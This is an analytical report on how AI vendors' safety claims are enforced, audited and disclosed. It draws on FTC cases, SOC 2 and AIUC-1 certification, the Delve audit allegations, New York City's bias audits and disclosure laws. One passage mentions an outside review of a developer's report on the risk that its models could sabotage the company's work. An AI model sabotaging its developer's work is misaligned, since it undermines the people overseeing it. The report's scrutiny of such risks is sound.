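IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software, advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The company thus claimed both that its software was unbiased and that its training was the reason. The FTC disputed both claims in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. It alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to make variants of those images, and that it had no tests to support its claim of zero bias.

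The FTC could also draw on public evidence about the bias claim. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to the standards institute NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. An outsider could not check the training claim by testing the software, because tests don't show how many people were in its training data.

IntelliVision trained its own software, but manufacturers built it into other products, including a home security system sold by IntelliVision's parent company. A manufacturer that repeated IntelliVision's "zero bias" claim in its own advertising would have had no test to support it. The FTC's case also covered what IntelliVision told business customers in sales presentations, so an AI vendor can't assume that the rules apply only to public advertising.

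More than 800 schools were using Evolv's AI-powered security scanners. The FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv denies wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

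A company that sells an AI guardrail faces the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. It can make either rate look impressive by adjusting the filter's setting, so a buyer needs both rates at the setting customers will use.

### Claims to investors and families

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices similar claims in the investment business. In March 2024, it settled its first "AI washing" cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC had charged both with making false statements about their use of AI, and they paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

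In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Such orders do not accuse a company of wrongdoing. In January 2026 Kentucky sued the owner of Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company's chatbots had endangered children.

State suits against OpenAI treat general assurances of safety as claims to consumers. Eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The Arizona Attorney General put the theory in the title of the state's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. OpenAI trains its own models, but the same theory could apply equally to a company that sells a chatbot built on one of them.

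California sued OpenAI in November over cybersecurity incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The allegation covers the company's internal development and testing as well as the behavior of a product on sale.

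All of these are allegations. In response to the October suits, OpenAI said its protections for different age groups were the best in the industry and that it wanted to work with states on rules for every company, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). If courts accept the states' theory, an application company that calls its chatbot safe for teenagers may have to support that claim much as it would have to support an advertised error rate.

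### What the companies had to do

| Company | Payment | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | None | Explain advertised metrics or hire an auditor; tell customers about known limits and misuses | Five years from September 2024, unless rescinded |
| Evolv | None | Let certain schools cancel contracts; make no false claims about detection or testing | Court order, which both sides requested in November 2024 |
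| DoNotPay | $193,000 | Notify people who subscribed from 2021 to 2023; make no claim to perform like a lawyer without evidence | Final since early 2025 |
| IntelliVision | None | Make no claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing | Final since January 2025, for 20 years |
| Workado | None | Keep evidence for and against its claims; email subscribers about the case | Final since August 2025, for at least 20 years |

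The FTC voted unanimously for both the DoNotPay and IntelliVision orders. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* gives the length of the IntelliVision order. Evolv's order covers only school contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but those schools may benefit more from the chance to leave a multi-year contract than from a small refund.

These payments are too small to deter much by themselves. In the earlier example, a safety page brought in $200,000 of profit and cost $1,000 to write. If exposure cost the company only the $193,000 that DoNotPay paid, faking the practices would still leave it $6,000 ahead, even if it were certain to be caught. Legal fees and lost customers add to the cost, and for a small start-up they may exceed the payment itself.

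A second offense can cost a company far more than the first. According to the FTC's April 2025 announcement about Workado, the maximum civil penalty for violating a final order is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each of 100 misleading advertisements as a violation, the maximum would exceed $5 million. Companies under these orders therefore have a strong reason to check their future claims, but other companies that make similar claims face no such penalty for a first offense.

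### How far the record can be trusted

Investigators established or alleged facts that outsiders would have found very hard to learn, such as how many people appeared in IntelliVision's training data. Most of these claims remain unproven. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" a company has broken the law, and a settlement usually ends the matter before a judge weighs the evidence. A company may settle because the allegations are true or because agreeing to keep better records costs less than a trial.

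Some allegations deserve more confidence than others. Anyone can compare Workado's advertisements with the students' published results, and NIST's test results are also public. But readers must take the Texas finding about Pieces largely on trust, because they have neither the company's calculations nor the investigators' objections to them.

Agencies also choose their cases, and they have mostly chosen ones that involve bold and precise claims. Investigators can check "zero bias", "all weapons" and "98.3%" against the evidence more easily than "safe and trustworthy". A vendor that publishes an error rate may face more legal risk than one that offers only vague assurances, even if the first vendor has done more testing. Laws that require companies to publish results in advance could reduce the advantage of vague claims, since companies would have to give figures however they worded their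 marketing.

The number of cases is not a measure of how often companies make false claims. An agency with enough staff for five AI advertising cases a year might bring five whether 20 companies or 2,000 were breaking the law. A clean record is similarly poor evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a vendor's safety claim is false, and agencies bring cases against one in every 100 companies that make false claims and never against honest ones. If the vendor has no case against it, the chance that its claim is false is still

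(0.50 × 0.99) / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 1) = 0.495 / 0.995 ≈ 49.7%.

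## What certificates and audits establish

A vendor with no enforcement case against it may just have escaped notice, so many business buyers ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. At least 14 of the 15 downstream agents in the AI Agent Index have one. The most common certificates cover data security and management procedures, and an auditor can issue them without querying the AI.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

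A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data and systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. For a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the company's safeguards, called controls, were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

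A control might require a second engineer to approve every software change. The auditor checks a sample of changes for these approvals. If they are all there, the control passes, even if one of the approved changes switched off the filter for messages about self-harm. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report was "never meant to be a security guarantee". The report provides even less assurance about what an assistant tells patients.

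ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it certifies a company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard targets this system, not the behavior of an AI agent. Suppose the twelve-person company that sells an assistant to clinics identifies wrong doses as a risk, puts an engineer in charge of it, sets a test and keeps the results. An auditor can confirm that the company followed its own procedure, which supports a process claim such as "we assess risks before release". But the company chose the test and the acceptable error rate, and the standard, like ISO 14001, sets no level of performance.

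### A certificate that tests the product

AIUC-1 does require tests of behavior. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

Two of the controls require outside specialists to run tests at least every three months, according to a copy of the text on the compliance website myctrl.tools. *Third-party testing for hallucinations* applies to products that produce text or speech. *Third-party testing of tool calls* applies to agents that act through other software, and covers unauthorized actions and access to restricted information. A third control, *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, requires the company itself to test significant changes before release and record the problems it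 finds. Its examples include adversarial prompting, so a company that met this control would hold much of the evidence for a claim that it does red-teaming.

The accounting firm Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits and has provisional accreditation to perform them, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it can get a certificate. As with Salesforce's 8,000 adversarial inputs, a buyer would also need to know how many of those prompts succeeded. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified company receives a badge for its website and a full report with the test results, which buyers should ask to see.

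Downstream companies already use the certificate. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the holders, and its own US firm has had one of its AI systems certified.

The certificate's main weakness is its scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, along with its tools, data and settings. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent and model version the audit covered, because a vague description usually means the certificate won't cover what they use. Zeltser also warns that vendors can satisfy some controls in the safety and society categories with documents alone. A parent or patient would probably care most about those categories.

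The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. BSI, the British standards organization, is one of the firms that audit policies and operational controls. AIUC does the technical testing, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

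AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money by insuring agents that fail. This does give them an incentive to look for failures, which rating agencies lack. The incentive is strongest for failures that lead to claims, such as an agent refunding the wrong customers. If an assistant gives a suicidal user a bad reply and nobody traces the harm to the product, the insurer pays nothing, so it has less reason to look for such failures.

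The accounting profession is entering the same market. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA and AIUC have developed a certification for AI systems and agents, which is now being piloted and is due to launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, founded by two students who dropped out of MIT in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and its customers include AI application companies. In December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to the public. Delve confirmed the exposure, blamed it on human error, and denied the sender's claim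 that the reports were fraudulent.

In March 2026 a customer published an analysis of the files under the pseudonym DeepDelver. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that 493 of 494 draft SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about device security, and that nearly all repeated the same grammatical mistakes. The 259 Type II drafts allegedly had identical tests and conclusions. Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusion while the customer's description of its own business was still blank. One draft apparently came from a test entry with random letters typed as the company's name.

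DeepDelver also alleged that Delve's software offered a complete trust page, ready to publish, before the customer had done any work. According to the allegations, the page for DeepDelver's own employer listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that the employer had not done. DeepDelver also claimed that 321 of 322 public trust pages listed identical controls. The accountant Oliver repeats this figure in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* without having verified it.

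Delve denied faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It says that reports overlap because companies follow the same standards, that auditors supplied the templates, and that the pre-filled board minutes and policies were starting points for customers to edit. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and halted automation related to audit work. The same statement accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and using data from a cyberattack.

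The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, but neither IANS (March 31) nor The Tech (April 9) reported a finding by a court or regulator. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* doesn't report one either. It quotes an AICPA notice that discusses auditors "if" they turn out to have broken professional standards. The claims about how the final reports were produced are therefore still allegations.

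Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. Delve's explanation fits the shared descriptions of controls fairly well, because many small software companies buy the same cloud services and follow the same checklist. It fits the identical results less well. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each report covered a different company, and each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of them lost one would be

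0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.000002, or about two in a million.

The sentence therefore very likely came from a template. This does not prove that auditors signed without checking, since an auditor could have tested the controls and corrected the draft. DeepDelver says that finished reports for several companies matched their drafts except for the signature. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because they should show which records each auditor sampled, when, and what was in them.

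DeepDelver's account of buyers fits Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence. Many large customers never opened the employer's SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration test, and the employer lost several deals because it couldn't answer their questions honestly. IANS recommends that companies randomly pick five to ten controls from their own trust page and look for current evidence of each. A buyer could ask for the same evidence. If half the controls on a page don't exist, five random checks have a 97% chance of exposing at least one missing control. If one in ten doesn't exist, ten checks have a 65% chance.

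Few people check the auditors. Oliver says oversight is split between the AICPA, state boards and, for listed companies, the SEC, and asks who protects the private companies that rely on SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms review one another's work under an AICPA program, but Lema AI points out that a new firm can sell audits before its first review. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has since given reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work.

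### New York City's bias audits

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, but the law doesn't set a passing score.

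In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override the rest. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. A company whose recruiters see a score beside every application can say that the recruiters weigh the score with everything else, and so post nothing.

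Nobody outside these 391 companies knows how many of them use tools that the law covers. If all of them do, the 18 audits mean that 4.6% complied, and if only the 18 audited companies do, the rate is 100%. A missing audit may mean that the employer is breaking the law or that the law does not apply to it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published audits may also be unrepresentative, because an employer can commission an audit, see a poor ratio, and then decide that its tool isn't covered and leave the audit unpublished.

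The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency in charge had relied mainly on complaints but had received only two about such tools in two years. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

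An audit law for AI assistants would have the same problem if it covered only "high-risk" products and let vendors classify their own products.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors who depend on their clients for work have a reason to overlook faults. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that measured the effect of this incentive and what happens when it changes.

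Gujarat already required many factories to have outside auditors measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
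- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The old system produced largely false results. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

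Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, with the rate falling from 29% of readings to roughly 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest or more skilled auditors.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This modest average effect came mainly from the worst polluters.

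Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would achieve alone. The factories also had reason to fear the regulator, which could punish heavy polluters and even close them. More honest audits of AI products might not make the products safer unless buyers or regulators act on bad results.

All four features could carry over to AI audits. The table gives estimates of what they would add to the twelve-person company's costs, assuming that an ordinary audit costs $20,000, half of it for testing, and that a day of an employee's time costs $800.

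| Feature | How it could work for an AI product | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator or group of large buyers draws the auditor from an approved list | Five days spent explaining the product to an unfamiliar auditor: $4,000 |
| Central payment | Vendors pay a fixed fee into a pool, which pays the auditors | 5% for administration: $1,000 |
| Repeat checks | Another tester reruns a random fifth of the tests | $2,000 |
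| Pay for accuracy | The pool holds back part of the auditor's fee until the repeat checks are done | Little, unless auditors raise their fees to cover the risk |

The total is $7,000, or 35% more than the ordinary audit. A large vendor would hardly notice, but a start-up might, so the pool could charge fees in proportion to revenue. Losing the cheapest audits would be a bigger shock. DeepDelver reports a quote of less than $2,000 for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work on both, including the reports.

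Rerunning a random sample of an auditor's tests would probably give the most for the money. Suppose an auditor reports 500 passed tests but invented 5% of them. A second tester who reruns 60 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one invented result. But answers vary from run to run, so one changed answer doesn't show that the auditor lied. To tell the difference, the tester would need the auditor's saved answers, a preserved copy of the product's settings and several runs of each question.

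### What an audit of a safety claim would need

An auditor needs a claim that a test could contradict. For example, the clinic company could claim that version 4 of its assistant contradicts the clinic's approved documents about a dose in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The claim should also state whether an omitted warning counts as an error.

An audit also requires access. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software. For the clinic assistant, an auditor would need the system prompt, the filter settings, the names and versions of the models, and the usage logs. The logs would show whether the filters ran for every customer. They would also supply real questions, which the outside testers of legal research tools lacked. The auditor should choose which conversations to review, since the company could leave out the bad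 ones. Clinics would have to agree to the use of patients' messages, and the company could remove names or have the auditor work on the company's computers.

A downstream company can't give auditors access to the model developer's training records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to confirm that the audit plan covers AI features and outside suppliers. For a safety claim the company inherits from the developer, that may mean only reading the developer's published test results and checking that they concern the model version the company uses.

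The auditor should test the product as customers buy it, with its documents, filters and default settings, preferably through an ordinary customer account that the company cannot recognize. In one of several small examples, a testing firm in a Singapore trial checked an insurer's public road-safety chatbot for hallucinations, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025). The firm used a language model to write questions from the chatbot's reference documents, then added others to see how consistently the chatbot answered. Where customers change the settings, as Salesforce's do, the auditor should test several real configurations as well as the default.

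The client must not be able to suppress the result. Suppose a weak product has a 30% chance of passing any one audit. A company that can commission three audits and publish the best has a

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

chance of ending up with a pass. Registering each audit publicly before it starts would prevent this, much as the researchers who tested the legal tools filed their questions in advance. The auditor could still leave out details that would help attackers, but should decide alone what the published conclusion says.

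An audit also goes out of date. If a company makes an average of *c* major changes a year, at random times, and has an audit every *T* years, the average share of the time when the latest audit still describes the product on sale is

(1 − e^(−*cT*)) / (*cT*).

If a company changes its product six times a year, an annual audit describes the current version only 17% of the time, and a quarterly audit 52% of the time. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are therefore a considerable improvement on a yearly certificate, but the company's customers would still have outdated results about half the time. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for new assessments after significant changes as well as on a schedule. Significant changes should include switching models, adding a tool that lets the agent act, and loosening a filter, but not correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt. The company can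 keep the cost down by rerunning automated tests after each change and bringing the auditor back only for major ones.

### Audits of frontier developers

The newest audit requirements apply to upstream developers. Illinois passed the first state law that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

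A federal arrangement is moving faster, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed an accord with the White House, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. They also hire the auditors themselves, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

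In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic let METR read passages removed from the public version, and METR said that it agreed overall but also published its disagreements with the company's reasoning. An outside expert could therefore test the argument, which a badge alone doesn't allow. But Anthropic invited the review and could decline the next one, whereas the Illinois law will make audits compulsory.

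None of these arrangements covers a company merely because it sells a product built on a rented model. They could still help such a company support an inherited claim if the auditors publish their findings and name the model versions they examined. For the clinic company, an Illinois audit might eventually show how well the developer manages the underlying model's risks. The auditor would not examine the clinic assistant's system prompt, its filters or what it tells patients about their medicines.

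## Which disclosure rules would make claims checkable

Most AI disclosure laws require companies to publish certain documents only if their revenue or computing power exceeds a set level. A twelve-person company that sells an assistant to clinics falls far below any such level, so it can advertise a "red-teamed" product without publishing anything about the tests.

A rule could instead require any company that advertises a safety method or result, whatever its size, to publish enough for a competent outsider to check the claim. The Texas settlement with Pieces already works roughly this way, since the company must explain a metric only if it advertises one.

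### The least a company would have to publish

A disclosure is sufficient if a reader can tell from it what evidence would disprove the claim. The table applies that standard to six common claims. Every entry also needs a test date, a product version and a list of significant changes since the test.

| Claim | Least disclosure | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned base model | Developer, model name and release; who hosts it; any further training | Read the developer's tests of that release; if the weights are public and unmodified, run an equality test |
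| Safety fine-tuning | Number and kind of training examples; results before and after, on harmful and harmless requests | Run a similar test on both versions |
| Guardrails | What each filter looks for; whether customers can switch it off; misses and false alarms at the default setting | Send labeled messages through a customer account |
| Red-teaming | Who attacked which version, when and for how long; how many attempts succeeded; what the company repaired | Question the testers; repeat the repaired attacks |
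| Stated error rate | Definition of an error; source of the questions; sample size; errors and refusals; who graded | Grade a new sample by the same definition |
| Human review | Share of outputs that people read; whether they read them before delivery; how often they change them | Compare the volume with the reviewers' hours; inspect sample records |

Some checks need the company's help. An outsider can't compare a model before and after fine-tuning unless the company keeps the earlier version available.

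A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows why the last row covers how often reviewers change the result. AI vendors in six states screen doctors' requests for approval of treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The reviewers therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not (58%). A vendor could truthfully say "Clinicians review our decisions" even if the clinicians had changed none. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit.

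### One trust page, rewritten

Suppose the clinic company's assistant receives 100,000 patient messages a month and answers each one. The left column shows the kind of wording found on many trust pages, and the right column shows what the company might publish instead. All figures are invented.

| Vague statement | Checkable replacement |
|---|---|
| "Built on an industry-leading aligned model" | "Version 4.2, released on June 3, runs on our own servers. We started from Model M, release 3.1, and trained it further." |
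| "Fine-tuned for safety" | "We used 2,400 examples about doses, emergencies and self-harm. Unsafe answers to 500 harmful requests fell from 60 to 20. Refusals of 500 harmless requests rose from 10 to 25." |
| "Protected by advanced guardrails" | "A filter checks every patient message for signs of self-harm, and clinics cannot switch it off. In June it missed 12 of 300 messages that showed such signs and flagged 90 of 6,000 that did not." |
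| "Red-teamed by experts" | "In May, two nurses and a security firm, named below, spent 60 hours attacking version 4.1. Of 400 attempts, 31 succeeded. We fixed 27, and those attacks fail on version 4.2. The other four involve patients who report two different doses." |
| "Hallucination-free" | "Pharmacists checked 3,000 random conversations from June. In two, the assistant contradicted the clinic's documents about a dose. In 240, it declined to answer." |
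| "Clinicians in the loop" | "A nurse reads 5% of answers, up to two days after patients receive them, and corrects about one in 50." |
| "Always improving" | "Since these tests we have reworded appointment reminders. The model, the filter and the instructions about doses are the same." |

A clinic can use these numbers to plan for the filter's errors. The filter misses 4% of messages that show signs of self-harm and wrongly flags 1.5% of the rest. If the clinic receives 100,000 messages a month and one in 1,000 shows such signs, the filter will miss about four a month and raise about 1,500 false alarms, which staff will need time to read.

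If a company finds two dose errors in 3,000 conversations, the observed rate is one in 1,500. With so few errors, the true rate could be as high as one in 480 at the 95% confidence level, so the company could not yet claim a rate below one in 1,000.

The nurse's work is plausible, since reading 5,000 answers at a minute each takes about half of a full-time job. If the company had claimed that a clinician read every answer, a reader could have calculated that this would take the full-time work of ten of its twelve people.

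Few companies would publish such a page unless a law or a large customer required it, because it would look worse than a competitor's page of vague safety claims.

### Proposed formats

An agent-specific system card would be a good place to document most of these claims, because it covers the finished product, including its tools and filters. Only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had one. The format has no required contents, so a company could fill a long card with only the tests its product passed. For the clinic company, two pages built around the table would be more useful than 100 pages of prose, provided the company updated them with each new version.

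In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a "safety card" to accompany open-weight models, including modified ones, on sites such as Hugging Face. The developer would name the base model and any other model that shaped the new one, for instance by writing its training examples or scoring its answers. The card would list the kinds of safety training used and whether people or another AI supplied the judgments. It would also record how the model responded to direct harmful requests, role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns, with the size and date of the test. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to retest it and update or replace the card.

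If Cursor had published such a card for Composer 2, its customers would have known from the first day that the model came from Kimi K2.5. But many of the entries are checkboxes, much like the hospital group's yes-or-no questionnaire. A developer can check off "Red-team testing conducted" or resistance to role-play attacks without giving a number, and benchmark results are optional. The card also isn't meant for closed models that companies rent, and it has little room to describe a system prompt or document search.

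Chae and colleagues support the proposal with a survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had what they count as safety-specific fields. That figure probably overstates how many provide useful safety information, because the analysis relies on keywords. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card could count for mentioning a model's multilingual capabilities. Their finding that popular models were no better documented than others is firmer.

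Cards describe tests, most of them run before release. The AI Disclosures Project, based at the Social Science Research Council, wants outsiders to see what happens afterward. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note that many safeguards in a developer's own chatbot may be missing when another company reaches the model through an API. They found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, such companies add their own guardrails. They recommend giving researchers structured access to usage logs and business metrics, with legal protection for those who provide or use the data.

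Unlike a card written before launch, access to a company's logs could settle whether a filter ran on last month's messages. The project's own data are less relevant to application companies because they cover what large developers publish, not how many small vendors run a filter. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six universities, and found that 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion and hallucination. The clinic company's logs also contain patients' messages, so monthly counts of messages received, checked, flagged and passed to a nurse would give buyers much of the benefit with less risk to privacy.

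### Publication laws and whom they bind

Publication duties are in force in California and the European Union, but the EU postponed some of its duties in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates, and Chae and colleagues give the thresholds for developers in both places. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes a New York law that is about to take effect.

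| Law | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | A protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | A safety framework | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
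| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Their protocol for suicide and self-harm | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers, with an exemption for many free and open models | Documentation for companies that build on the model | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide chatbots or AI-generated media, and some that use them | That a user is dealing with AI, or that content is artificial | In force since August 2, 2026; extra time to mark content from older systems ended December 2 |
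| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit | Instructions and accuracy figures for business users, among other duties | Delayed to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| US health software certification | Developers of certified health-record software that offers predictive tools | 31 facts about each tool | Ends December 28, 2026 |

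None of these laws would require the clinic company to back up its claim of "red-teamed by experts". If it sold the assistant in Europe, it would have to make sure patients knew they were talking to a machine, which is useful to them but isn't evidence that the assistant is safe.

SB 243 comes closest to the claim-based approach for one kind of product, though it requires operators to publish a plan rather than results. As enacted, it also requires them to report annually to a state office from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to crisis services. A count of 500 referrals could come from a careful company or from one with many distressed users. The count would be more informative if operators also reported how many conversations needed a referral.

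The EU AI Act helps application companies with the safety claims they inherit from the underlying model, because it requires many model developers to give them documentation. But a company that builds on a free, open model is often not entitled to any, because the developer is exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The models that companies fine-tune are often exempt.

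A company that modifies a model can take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing that went into the original model. Cursor would be well over that threshold if Lee Robinson was right that three quarters of the computing for Composer 2 was Cursor's own. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing but can still weaken a model's refusals, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to whether customers need to know about a change.

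Under the Omnibus, companies that exempt their own AI systems from the high-risk category must still register them in an EU database. A company may decide that a system used in a listed area is exempt because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these companies, but according to Cooley, the Parliament and Council refused. Once the duty applies, researchers will be able to count the companies that exempted themselves. New York City's law on hiring tools has no such duty, so nobody could count how many of the 373 employers without a published audit had exempted themselves.

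### The health software label

The US health rule requires the most detailed product-level disclosure of any law in the table, but it is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, and what its known risks are. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter to the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC).

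ONC had itself promoted the label, urging clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" When it later proposed to drop the requirement, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the label requirement. It also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion in that title is the expected saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

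ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the label while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but replies, as some public commenters did, that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety. That seems right, since a purchasing committee can refuse to buy a tool that was tested only on patients much younger than the hospital's own. Hospitals can still demand all 31 facts by contract. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small clinic's supplier may refuse to negotiate.

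### What compulsory disclosure changed elsewhere

US water suppliers must send customers a yearly report on contaminants. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found that larger suppliers in Massachusetts, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. These suppliers already had to test their water by set methods, so the mailing revealed measurements they already had. A law that required AI companies to publish test results but not to run any tests would reveal less.

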